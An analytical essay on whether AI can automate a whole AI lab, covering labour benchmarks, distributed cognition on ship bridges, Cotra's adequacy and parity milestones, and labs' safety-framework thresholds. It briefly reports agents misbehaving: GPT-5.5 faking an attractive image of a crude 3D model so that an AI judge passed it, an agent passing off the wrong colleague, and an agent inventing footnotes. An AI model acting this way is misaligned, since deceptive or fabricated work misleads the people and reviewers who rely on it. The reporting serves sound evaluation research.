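The Remote Labor Index, built by the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests whether agents can complete whole commissions. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 real projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, data analysis and video animation. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. An agent gets the client's brief and files and must return finished work. Human judges then decide whether it is at least as good as the paid professional's.

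The best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects when the index came out. By July 2026, the best agent was Claude Fable 5, which passed on 15.8% according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*; The Decoder reports 16.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now.

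The agents' success rate didn't fall as projects got longer for humans. They couldn't do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished some work in minutes that takes a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore doesn't use time horizons for the index, although it accepts that they work for coding. Forecasting when AI can do a job by extending a time horizon is better justified for coders than for remote workers in general.

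The Center also built an AI judge to reduce the need for human judges, and tuned it on earlier AI models. When it judged newer models, it passed two to three times as much work as people did. GPT-5.5, for example, made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, which takes the same computer skills that the agents lacked. A lab that had agents both do the work and check it could have the same problem.

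These projects suit a drop-in worker because each is self-contained, with no colleagues, no history and no competing demands on anyone's time. For the same reason, a high score wouldn't show that an agent could join an AI lab. Much of the work is also visual design of a kind that labs seldom do, so a low score is weak evidence that labs will be hard to automate.

OpenAI's GDPval, the benchmark on which GPT-5.2 matched industry experts, has a similar gap. Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better still. Hundreds of experts helped build the benchmark's tasks, which come from 44 occupations, and experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. But each task is a single request with the relevant material supplied. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.2 scored only 2.5%. The contrast shows how much "as good as a professional" depends on the work assigned, but it doesn't isolate the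 effect of moving from a task to a project, because the two tests differ in their mix of work as well as in its length.

TheAgentCompany, which Frank Xu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University released in December 2024, tests agents in a simulated small software company. The company has its own code repository, file storage and chat system, and language models play the other employees. Agents attempt 175 tasks in areas such as engineering, project management and finance. The best agent completed 24% of them at first, and about 30% after an update in 2025. Those scores are too old to be a good guide to current agents, but one failure is still instructive. An agent that couldn't find the right person on the company chat gave another user that person's name. The simulated colleagues don't object to this, and they have no work of their own that changes once the agent joins.

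Epoch AI has argued that tests of job tasks will tend to overstate how close AI is to taking over jobs, because benchmarks have to be quick to run repeatedly, which favours clean tasks with a definite end. In early 2026, an Epoch AI writer tried a more realistic check by giving agents three tasks from the writer's own job. One agent rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but the site's predictions were badly off. Another wrote an article that still had so many small errors after some forty comments that the writer preferred to start again. A third copied a finished article into the publishing system but invented the footnotes, and at one point had its cursor over the button that would have sent the result to more than ten thousand subscribers.

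The writer spent under an hour on each attempt, and today's agents would surely do better. The writer gave even odds that AI could do all three by early 2029, but didn't expect to lose the job at that point. When AI does one part of a job well, another part that nobody had thought to list becomes the hard one. If AI could write better questions for Epoch AI's podcast, for instance, the hard part would be asking good follow-ups during the recording. Forecasters who reduce a job to one activity and predict when AI will master it will therefore tend to expect the job to be automated too early. Aschenbrenner's four-step account of what an AI researcher does is open to this objection, since it leaves out keeping a training run going.

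### Electric motors and redesigned factories

There is a historical case against expecting much from a worker who fits into the workplace as it is. The economic historian Paul David made it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which uses the electric motor as a parallel to explain why computers had done so little for productivity.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Many of the first factories to adopt electricity put a motor where the engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some power, but the work went on as before. The large gains came later, when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Buildings no longer had to carry heavy shafts, so they could be lighter and on one floor. Managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping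 the rest. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half some twenty years later, and productivity in manufacturing surged in the 1920s.

If AI follows the same course as factory electrification, a drop-in worker is like an electric motor put where the steam engine used to be. It is easy to adopt because the rest of the workplace stays the same, which is also why it brings only a small part of the possible gain.

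The parallel with factories is weaker for a lab than for most workplaces. Factory owners had sound buildings and working steam engines, and it often made financial sense to wait until they wore out. A software organisation runs mostly on code, permissions and habits, which people can change much faster. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours in total than its researchers. By mid-August they worked 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and by October they averaged 5.7 agent workdays a day per researcher. After the security failure in July, OpenAI's teams moved their training work into a hardened environment within weeks.

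This also makes Aschenbrenner's "sonic boom" less likely inside a lab than outside. The jump he describes requires a backlog of weaker models that firms haven't yet put to use. A lab that adopts each new model as it arrives has little backlog, so it should see a series of smaller gains.

Another difference is that AI workers can be copied. A factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor ran the same machines at about the same pace, whereas a lab could run thousands of copies of a good drop-in worker day and night, so some of the gain would come without any redesign. But a team of ten that can add one colleague without changing how it works can't add a thousand that way, because someone has to divide up the work, review it and decide whose experiments get the chips. The drop-in picture is therefore most plausible for the first AI worker, but a fast takeoff depends on adding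 many more.

The workers could also help with the reorganisation. Agents that can rewrite a lab's tools can also write the software for assigning work and checking results, and they could propose ways of running the lab that no manager would think of. The motors in David's factories could do none of this. It is uncertain how quickly the reorganisation would go, because changing a workflow is faster than finding out whether the new one is better. A lab that tries a new way of choosing experiments has to wait for the experiments to finish before it can judge the change. This is still a good reply for anybody who expects a fast takeoff, but it gives up part of the original idea, since the drop-in worker was attractive because nobody would have to reorganise anything.

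Cotra and Narayanan disagree about whether this learning can happen inside AI companies. Narayanan thinks AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks in real organisations, which limits how fast it can advance. Cotra worries that AI companies could get most of what they need from simulated environments and from using the systems themselves. Cotra's route is more direct for automating a lab, because the lab is itself a real organisation where its agents already work.

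Cotra and Narayanan agreed on what would count as evidence. Cotra imagined AI systems inside the companies rising to the level of team leads, handling purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. Narayanan said this would substantially change his views. OpenAI's September report shows agents far more active in every category of research work than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output.

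## What does a lab do that no single role contains?

Nobody at a frontier lab trains a frontier model alone. Researchers, engineers and managers each know part of what it takes, and they rely on code, logs and habits that other people left behind. The case for treating the lab itself as the thing AI has to match begins here. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A lab's results come from interactions among roles, tools and records.
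2. Some of the knowledge this requires lies in those interactions, and no one person has it.
3. AI built to match individuals doesn't acquire this knowledge merely by matching them.
4. So AI could match every role in a lab and still not match the lab.

The conclusion is weaker than it may sound. AI might still match or overtake a lab, but success in every role wouldn't guarantee it.

### How a navigation team fixes a ship's position

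The second premise sounds odd, since knowledge normally belongs to somebody. The classic attempt to make sense of it is *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995). Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive anthropologist, studied navigation on the bridges of US Navy ships in the 1980s, and he treats the whole navigation team, including its tools, as the unit that does the thinking. In this approach, known as distributed cognition, a group of people with their tools can work something out even though no member goes through all of the reasoning.

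When a ship is close to land, a team of up to ten people fixes its position about every three minutes. Charles Bazerman describes the cycle in *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996), a set of reviews of the book. At a signal over the intercom, sailors on both sides of the ship aim their sights at three landmarks and read off the bearing of each, its compass direction in degrees. A recorder on the bridge writes the numbers in a log and repeats them aloud. A plotter then draws a line on the chart for each bearing. The ship lies on all three lines, so its position is where they cross. Another sailor measures the depth of the water, while the navigator and an assistant supervise. No one on the team ever knows everything that is going on.

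In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly high rates of error among navigation teams on the ships they observed, but the teams caught and corrected virtually all of the mistakes. Two lines of bearing are enough to give a position, but the teams plotted a third as a check, because one wrong bearing makes the small triangle between the lines visibly larger. The sailor taking a bearing may see it as just three digits, whereas the plotter has to treat it as a direction and so is more likely to notice one that makes no sense. Senior members had worked their way up through the junior jobs, so they could often guess how a mistake had happened. Some ships also had an evaluator, who did none of the calculations and only watched for errors.

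Hutchins argues that groups must have abilities that nobody could predict from knowing their members, because these abilities depend on how the group is organised. A group can also do worse than one person, and when he simulated communities of simple neural networks, more communication didn't always help.

Much of this applies to an AI lab, whose staff also see different parts of the work, catch one another's mistakes because they use the same result for different purposes, and learn on the job how to work together. But a ship has a true position, and its crew takes a new fix every few minutes. A lab may wait months to find out whether a decision about a training run was right, and may never find out whether a different decision would have been better.

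Navigation is also routine, while a lab has to discover things. Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science, raises this objection in the same symposium, but he thinks the history of science shows that major discoveries also belong to whole scientific communities and their instruments. He even denies that individual minds discover anything. His argument doesn't require that claim, which is hard to reconcile with how highly the lab employees in Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey rated their best colleagues.

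The ship example also partly supports the other side. According to Seifert and Hutchins, one person navigates alone for most of a voyage, and the team forms near land because the work then comes too fast for one person. An AI that works 30 times faster than a person might not need the team. But it would lose the colleagues who look at the same number in a different way, and on these ships they caught many of the errors.

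### One idea on its way into a training run

The easiest way to judge the first premise is to follow an idea through a lab. Labs publish little about how they choose what goes into a large training run, so some of the details are imagined. Suppose a researcher thinks of a form of attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others, that needs less computation.

The researcher writes a page on the idea and how much compute it might save. The head of the team decides whether to give it some of the team's compute. Colleagues check the idea at this stage, mostly from memory. One of them may recall that a similar idea failed last year, and why. If the idea survives, someone has to turn it into a plan for experiments. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers and found that work often changes hands at this point, as when a junior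 researcher carries out an adviser's idea.

The researcher, or an agent the researcher directs, then writes the code and tries it on small models, and an engineer reviews it. Forethought's interviewees said labs remove most bugs in small tests like these. The team can now hand over working code and encouraging results.

Results from small models can mislead, so the researcher's idea needs a larger test. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. Whoever allocates the research chips has to weigh the larger test against other teams' requests. A second team repeats the comparison between the new method and the old one, in case the researcher tuned the new one more carefully, and hands over a graph of the gain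 at several model sizes.

The person in charge of the training run decides whether the idea goes in, and by now it has to work with everything else that is changing. The data team may be altering the mix of documents, and the engineers who run the finished model for customers may find that the new attention is slow on their chips. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert, who builds language models, argues that the best researchers make many ideas work together, whereas agents are good at improving a single number. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the tuning that follows a model's main training, is in getting the last 1% to 3% of performance.

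Finally, the lab's research leaders commit thousands of chips to a fixed training recipe for months. If the loss jumps in the sixth week, the engineers monitoring the run need to know which of the many changes could have caused it. The best clue may be a remark in somebody's notes on the larger test. By this point, four people or groups have made decisions about the idea, and probably none has seen all the evidence.

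A defender of role milestones can reply that each of these steps is somebody's task, so an AI that could do all the tasks could do all of the lab's work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) shows what a list of those tasks might look like. It is modeled on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs but is far too general about AI research. Epoch AI's list has sixty-odd tasks in six categories: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Run, for example, includes watching training runs, keeping the hardware healthy and keeping the service to users reliable. Epoch AI split a task when its parts seemed likely to be automated at very different times, and tried to add more detail where the work requires taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe.

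Epoch AI admits that its automation ratings are quite subjective. A rating of 0 means AI adds nothing. At 3, AI does large parts of the task while a person directs it closely and combines the results. At 5, AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

The task list covers part of coordination, since it includes deciding and communicating. But the ratings apply to each task separately. A lab could earn a 5 for both writing up results and allocating compute, yet still allocate its compute badly because the write-up left out the one failed test that mattered. Doing every task is enough only if each task gets the information it needs from the others. With that condition added, the first premise still holds despite the objection.

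Epoch AI also warns that future AI systems may make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, in which case a list based on human workflows would miss what matters. For instance, AIs that can share results in some other way may not need to write memos. A low rating for writing memos could then mean only that the task had disappeared. The institutional view has the same problem. Some of the handovers in the attention example may exist only because people can't read all of one another's notes.

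### Knowledge that nobody has yet

One objection to the second premise is that the lab's employees and files together contain all of the lab's knowledge. If so, saying that knowledge lies "in the interactions" only means that it is spread across people and documents.

The best counterexample again comes from a ship. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes how a navigation team responded when an important piece of equipment failed as their large ship was entering harbour. After a rather chaotic search for a new way to share the work, the team settled into a stable arrangement that a good designer might have chosen. The sailors thought some of it through deliberately, but they didn't plan how to divide the mental work. Each adapted to the demands of the moment, and the adaptations fitted together. Hutchins argues that the team was working in the new way before any of its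 members understood it.

The premise seems stronger than this single incident supports. Hutchins allows that the sailors may have learned the arrangement once it existed. Nobody had the knowledge at first, but the sailors could have acquired it later, and an observer with a tape recorder could write it down.

An organisation's knowledge also stays scattered for the more ordinary reason that people in different settings see different things. Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, studied how people solved problems with new manufacturing equipment after field tests and in its first use in factories. They found that different settings held different clues to what was wrong, exposed people to different ideas and offered different resources. Similarly, the engineers who run an AI model for customers see failures that the people who trained it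 don't, and a fault that puzzles one team may be obvious to someone who has worked with both.

Some of what a lab needs to know is scattered, unrecorded or not yet noticed by anyone, and bringing it together takes time and access. The second premise therefore holds in this plainer form, which is enough for the argument and doesn't require a group mind.

### What AI learns by matching individuals

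Labs keep running even though people often leave. Navy navigation teams also replace members frequently, and Seifert and Hutchins describe them as places where newcomers can learn the job by doing it. If people can pick up a lab's unwritten knowledge this way, AI presumably can too.

AI would even have some advantages. One researcher told Forethought that AI workers could keep a log of every experiment, including why somebody ran it and what they learned. AI could also review the entire research literature, which no person can do. Copies of a model that share the same weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) might also coordinate more easily than people do. But another interviewee thought that analysing past experiments gives only limited guidance on what to try next.

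A harder problem is that newcomers learn from people who already know the work. On the ships, experienced sailors could see what a novice had misunderstood because they had once done the same job. Engineers at a lab can likewise correct an AI that replaces one of their colleagues, but if the lab replaces everybody within a few weeks, no experienced person is left to notice that a result looks wrong. AI reviewers could fill the gap, but copies of one model may miss the same mistakes.

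A lab would probably replace people more gradually than that, but fast takeoff scenarios leave little time to do so. *AI 2027* allows a few months between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher. In that time, the new AIs might see only one full-sized training run from start to finish before they took over the researchers' jobs.

Gradual replacement could also make the people who remain less capable. If agents do all the junior work, the next generation of human reviewers will never have done it themselves. Owen's interviewees said labs might hold back from automating a task even when AI can do it, because researchers may need to know in detail how their experiments work.

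Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes much the same difficulty in economic terms. Research is limited by the raw inputs or by the means to divide, coordinate and recombine the work, whichever is scarcer. These means have usually improved quickly enough, and Anthropic's teams of agents are a recent improvement. But automation could increase a lab's workforce far faster than any lab has ever had to absorb new staff.

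The third premise is hard to reject, but only because it is limited to what AI gains from matching individuals alone. AI can learn the rest of what a lab does in other ways. The important questions for takeoff are how long this takes and whether it can happen as fast as software can be changed or only as fast as models can be trained.

### When matching the parts matches the whole

The fallacy of composition is mistakenly inferring that a whole has a property because each of its parts has it. Eleven excellent footballers don't necessarily make an excellent team. But some inferences of this kind are sound. For example, if every brick in a wall is red, the wall is red. Whether AIs that match every role in a lab would together match the lab depends on what it means for an AI to match a role.

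The claim that AI can do every job in a lab could mean that it does as well as top engineers and researchers on tests of their work. It wouldn't follow that AI could match the lab, because the tests leave out most of the dealings with colleagues on which the lab's results depend. The claim could also mean that an AI could take a person's place and respond to every message, request and emergency as that person would, or in a way that served the lab better. If this were true of everybody at once, even when all their colleagues were AIs too, it would follow that the lab would do at least as well as before.

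Greenblatt's broad reading of the superhuman AI researcher is close to the second meaning. A forecast goes wrong if it uses evidence about the first meaning, such as time horizons on software tasks, to predict when AI will meet the second.

Forethought's thought experiment avoids the fallacy by assuming 30 fast copies of every employee. The copies have the same skills as the originals, so they would presumably also know whom to ask and which results to distrust. The interviewees' answers are therefore better evidence about a copied lab than about one staffed with newly trained AIs that have never worked together.

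Defenders of the institutional view can also make mistakes. One AI system might know everything that goes into a model even if no employee does, since it might read all the lab's records and work in every team at once. An AI workforce also doesn't have to match a lab in every respect to be faster than it. AIs that coordinate badly but work 30 times as fast might still make much faster progress overall, and they might not need anything like a lab's human structure. Calculating how much faster would require estimates that the institutional argument doesn't provide.

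### What insiders name as bottlenecks

On the whole, people who work in labs talk more about compute and ideas than about coordination, which suggests that coordination may not be the main obstacle to automating a lab. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the largest of the recent interview studies. Its 25 participants included 11 current or former researchers at frontier companies and nine from universities. The table compares it with two smaller studies and the closed, day-and-a-half workshop that Toner and colleagues organised.

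| Source | When | Who took part | Main bottlenecks they named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | March 2024 | 5 current or former researchers at leading AI companies | Compute and the running time of experiments |
| Owen | Published August 2024 | 8 AI researchers and engineers | Reliability, planning, long contexts, deep reasoning, novelty |
| Toner and colleagues | July 2025 | People from AI companies, government, universities and civil society | Tasks that resist automation, real-world data, compute |
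| Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | 25 researchers | Compute (11 interviews), data (5); 15 separated having ideas from carrying them out |

Even the Forethought interviewee who hoped for large gains from better coordination suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments that companies already run despite their internal problems. Lambert predicts in Interconnects that people will always argue over who gets the chips, but he doesn't consider this a substantial source of friction. He worries more about how many agents anyone can use. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 tasks for agents every day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem soon.

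But insiders may be describing some of the same difficulties in other words. The workshop's participants worried about "messy" tasks, which have vague instructions, depend on a lot of context, involve other people or changing systems, and have no clear measure of success. Deciding whether the new attention method belongs in the training run is a good example. In the institutional view, the decision is about how a lab's parts fit together, but the researcher making it will probably experience it as a hard task. Toner and colleagues also note that a lab depends on people who raise money, hire staff and buy or rent computing hardware, none of whom is a research scientist or engineer.

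Owen's eight participants disagreed widely about how far automation would go. Two expected that within five years agents would carry out experiments from plain-language descriptions, which could automate at least half of their work. Two others expected only modest help, and one called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. They made these predictions in 2024, and coding agents have since made the first two participants' view look more accurate.

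In Field and colleagues' interviews, most researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Lab researchers have seen firsthand how earlier objections failed, but people who believe in fast progress are also more likely to join a lab, and their employers need to impress investors. The interviews can't show which group is right. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited, didn't choose them at random, and had one author alone sort the answers into themes.

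The 15 who separated ideas from execution often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. More recent evidence counts against part of this. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) has an AI design experiments on a research problem and interpret the results, while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments. It measures taste by how much computing time the AI's choices save, so a researcher with twice the taste reaches the same score in half the time on the same hardware. On eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts.

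People are thus no longer the only ones who can choose experiments well. But in *TasteVal* the AI is given the problem. It doesn't have to decide whether the chips should go to that problem or to another team's, or whether its solution will work alongside a dozen other changes to the same model. In the attention example, the test covers much of the researcher's job but little of the job of the person in charge of the training run.

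Workshop participants described several scenarios for automation. In one, AI takes over more and more of the work, and each gain speeds up the next. In a second, this process fizzles out because the gains shrink. In a third, Amdahl's law limits the gains. In the fourth, which Toner and colleagues call the expanding pie, people keep finding that progress requires a new kind of contribution that AI can't yet make. This last scenario is the closest to the institutional view because it suggests that a list of today's roles will always be incomplete.

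Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle the matter in advance. In mid-2025, people who expected slow progress could point to AI's struggles with using a mouse and keyboard, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools. As AI takes over more tasks, people who expect slow progress can always say that the easy ones were automated first. The workshop suggested measures to watch inside companies, including how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed and whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work. Both would reveal more about a lab than another coding test would, but companies choose whether to publish most of this information.

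## What would count as automating the whole lab?

The alternative to judging a lab job by job is to look at what the whole lab produces. To find out how much of that depends on people, one can imagine removing them. Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster who debated Narayanan, did this in a 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about the future of AI. Cotra describes three milestones that any sector of the economy could pass, AI research included:

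- Adequacy: with every human gone, machines still make some progress, however slowly.
- Parity: losing the machines would slow the work more than losing the humans.
- Supremacy: the work would go better without the humans.

No major sector has reached even adequacy. If everyone stopped farming tomorrow, for example, the harvest would be zero despite all the tractors. Tractors are still enormously valuable, since yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers went back to medieval methods. Chess is an example of supremacy, because a person paired with a chess computer can do no better than accept its every move.

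Earlier in the year, Cotra had proposed a definition of fully automated AI R&D that is stricter than parity. The leading AI company's research would count as fully automated if the company could fire all its "members of technical staff" (the usual title for researchers and engineers at these labs) and its technical progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Cotra calls the 25% fairly arbitrary, but she thinks a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast for people who expect powerful AI within a few years.

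### Why the two losses don't add up to 100%

The share of a lab's progress that would be lost without AI and the share that would be lost without people need not add up to 100%. Suppose people and AI together make 100 units of progress a month, people alone would make 25, and AI alone would make 30. Removing the AI would reduce progress by 75% and removing the people would reduce it by 70%, for a total of 145%. The total exceeds 100% because people and AI are complements here, meaning that each makes the other more productive. With close substitutes, the total can be less than 100%. For example, a house with two generators, either of which can power it alone, loses no power when one of them fails.

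The table gives invented numbers for a lab at different stages. At each stage, people and AI together make 100 units.

| Stage | People alone | AI alone | Loss without AI | Loss without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 50 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Adequacy | 40 | 2 | 60% | 98% |
| Parity | 25 | 30 | 75% | 70% |
| Cotra's 25% test | 10 | 80 | 90% | 20% |
| Supremacy | 5 | 110 | 95% | None (a gain of 10%) |

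Parity depends only on what AI and people would each produce alone, not on what they achieve together. The loss without AI is 100 minus what people produce alone, and the loss without people is 100 minus what AI produces alone, so losing the AI hurts more whenever AI alone outproduces people alone. A lab at parity may still need its researchers badly. The lab in the table would lose 70% of its progress by firing them.

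The progress multiplier in *AI 2027* measures only how much software progress a lab would lose without AI, which is 80% for a multiplier of 5. It doesn't measure how much progress would remain without the staff, so a lab with a multiplier of 5 could still come to a stop soon after its staff stopped working.

Cotra suspects the best labs are still in roughly that position. If teams of agents took over all AI research today, she thinks they would probably get catastrophically stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she isn't sure, since tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years. She expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years after that, and supremacy within another year, because a company at parity would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands.

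Adequacy will be hard to notice. A company has no reason to hand its research to AIs that can only just manage it, so nobody will run the test when AI could first pass it. Parity is also hard to observe directly, because a lab with both people and AI sees only their combined results.

### From the superhuman coder to a choice between staff and AI

The AI Futures Project has moved towards tests of this kind. *AI 2027* defined the superhuman coder by the speed and number of its agents. The AI Futures Project's newer milestone, the automated coder, is met if an AI project with no human coders would go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The AI may use 5% of the project's computing power.

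By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were describing the automated coder as an AI capable enough that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Both versions amount to Cotra's parity, applied only to coding.

Parity is a weaker condition than the phrase "full automation of coding" suggests. Kokotajlo's median guess in August was that engineers would be coding 20 times faster with AI than without it when the milestone arrived. Human engineers could then be more productive than ever, while AI alone might only just match engineers who have no AI. If so, firing the engineers would cut the lab's coding output by 95%.

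The definition of a superhuman AI researcher changed in a similar way in December 2025, when the AI Futures Project dropped the requirements for 30-fold speed and numbers. It now describes an AI that can fully automate AI R&D and make all human researchers obsolete. The condition in the model is narrower. The AI must qualify as an automated coder and, while using 1% of the company's computing power, have as much research taste as a team of humans who are all as skilled as the project's top researcher.

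In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a superhuman AI researcher arrives roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

This resembles parity, except that AI alone has to beat a team of the world's best people instead of the company's present staff. If the present staff could make 25 units a month without AI, the best team might make 50, and AI alone would have to make more than that. But the best people would presumably also use AI, and the November wording doesn't compare AI alone with a mixed team of people and AI. If a mixed team could make 100 units and AI alone made 60, AI would have reached the milestone, but human researchers would still be very valuable. They would become obsolete only at or near what Cotra calls supremacy.

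The group's November 2026 forecast of 2027 appears to return to its original schedule, but it uses a definition without the 30-fold requirements. The original definition would give a later date, although the new one makes up some of the difference by using the best researchers in the world as the comparison, not just those at one company.

The new wording also answers part of the institutional objection, because it describes a whole research staff even though the milestone is still named after a single worker. A company that relied solely on AI researchers would need them to divide up work, pass on results and settle disagreements among themselves, so AIs that succeeded at separate jobs but failed as a team wouldn't qualify.

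### What the labs' safety frameworks measure

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list the capabilities that would call for stronger precautions. Several include thresholds for automated AI research. Some thresholds describe the staff AI could replace, and others describe how fast AI is improving.

Anthropic has used both. According to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), it split its threshold into two levels in March 2025. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work. The higher level required a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling", roughly the growth of computing power after allowing for better algorithms.

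The entry-level job proved a hard standard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't met it, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, the company published a complete rewrite of the policy, with a new threshold that AI would reach by compressing two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one.

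Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities. Doubling productivity would be a much lower threshold, because researchers' labour is only one input to progress. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI would have to speed up researchers' work by 4 to 9 times to double overall progress, and by perhaps 10 times to sustain that pace as the easier improvements run out.

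Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July. As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which is close to a removal test with a limit on the price. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of progress, at the baseline pace, in one year.

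Anthropic measures the doubling against both the pace it would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, so a lab can't meet the threshold just by hiring people or buying chips. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

A lab can satisfy all this and still depend completely on its staff. If AI exactly doubles a lab's progress, giving up AI would cut that progress in half, which puts the lab in the first row of the table of stages, before adequacy. The acceleration threshold is useful because faster progress could be dangerous whoever is responsible for it, but it doesn't measure how replaceable people are.

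On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its share offering that it had met the acceleration threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on its observations of current ones. A day earlier, the system card (a technical and safety report) for Claude Mythos 5.2 had given Anthropic's judgment that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The model also didn't seem close to being able to replace the research staff. The two statements are compatible because the prospectus describes where the company's research is heading, while the system card describes a single model. They would conflict if the threshold were defined only by what one model can do.

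It makes sense to count expected progress because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. In an earlier version of the prospectus, on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July were already past the threshold. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

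OpenAI also combines a type of worker with a rate of progress. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level of self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research-scientist agent, or if it produces an improvement as large as one model generation in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the agent a leading indicator and the speedup a lagging one, so it treats automating the role as an early sign that the whole lab will be automated. In the framework's first version, from December 2023, the top level included a model that could do AI research entirely by itself.

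The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, had a level for AI that could automate the whole AI research pipeline at a fraction of the cost of human labour. It had another for AI that could greatly accelerate research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. By September 2025, the automation level had moved towards a smaller unit, requiring AI that could do all the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. "Any team" could mean any single team, with the rest of the company still in place, or all the teams at once. Only the second would amount to automating the lab's research.

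| Framework | What AI could replace or provide | How fast progress would be |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | All entry-level AI research work | Dramatic acceleration in effective scaling |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All research scientists and engineers, at competitive cost | Two years of progress in one, with AI as a substantial cause |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A mid-career engineer's help for every researcher (High); a superhuman research scientist (Critical) | One model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time (Critical) |
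| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Any team working on improving AI, at comparable cost | Substantially faster than in the past |

Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had told its staff about a separate scale with five levels of AI: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and, at the top, "Organizations", meaning AI that can do the work of an organisation. The top level describes whole-lab automation better than anything in the frameworks, but it is much too vague to use as a test because it doesn't specify what kind of organisation the AI must match, for how long, or how many people could still work there.

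### Measures that don't require firing anyone

No lab will dismiss its researchers as a test, so evidence has to come from elsewhere. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far automation has gone and whether people can still oversee it. One comes close to a small removal test, comparing the results of people alone, AI alone, and mixed teams on the same research tasks. This would produce all three numbers that Cotra's milestones depend on.

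Such an evaluation would produce numbers for a task, however, and a lab's could be quite different. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations of this kind don't fully capture coordination across projects, vague objectives or slow feedback. The results would also depend on how expert the people were, which tasks the testers chose, and what the mixed teams had to do. If people mainly checked the AI's work and the mixed team still did better, their checking was useful. If people and AI worked on separate parts of the task, a better result wouldn't show whether the AI needed supervision.

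Most of the other metrics are records a company could keep as it works. Some of them bear directly on whether a lab could do without its staff:

- how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, such as setting research priorities, starting large training runs and releasing models
- which actions AI may take with and without human approval
- how many researchers the company employs, and how widely their performance varies
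- what share of research spending goes on computing power
- how computing power is divided among research activities, including running AI for internal use

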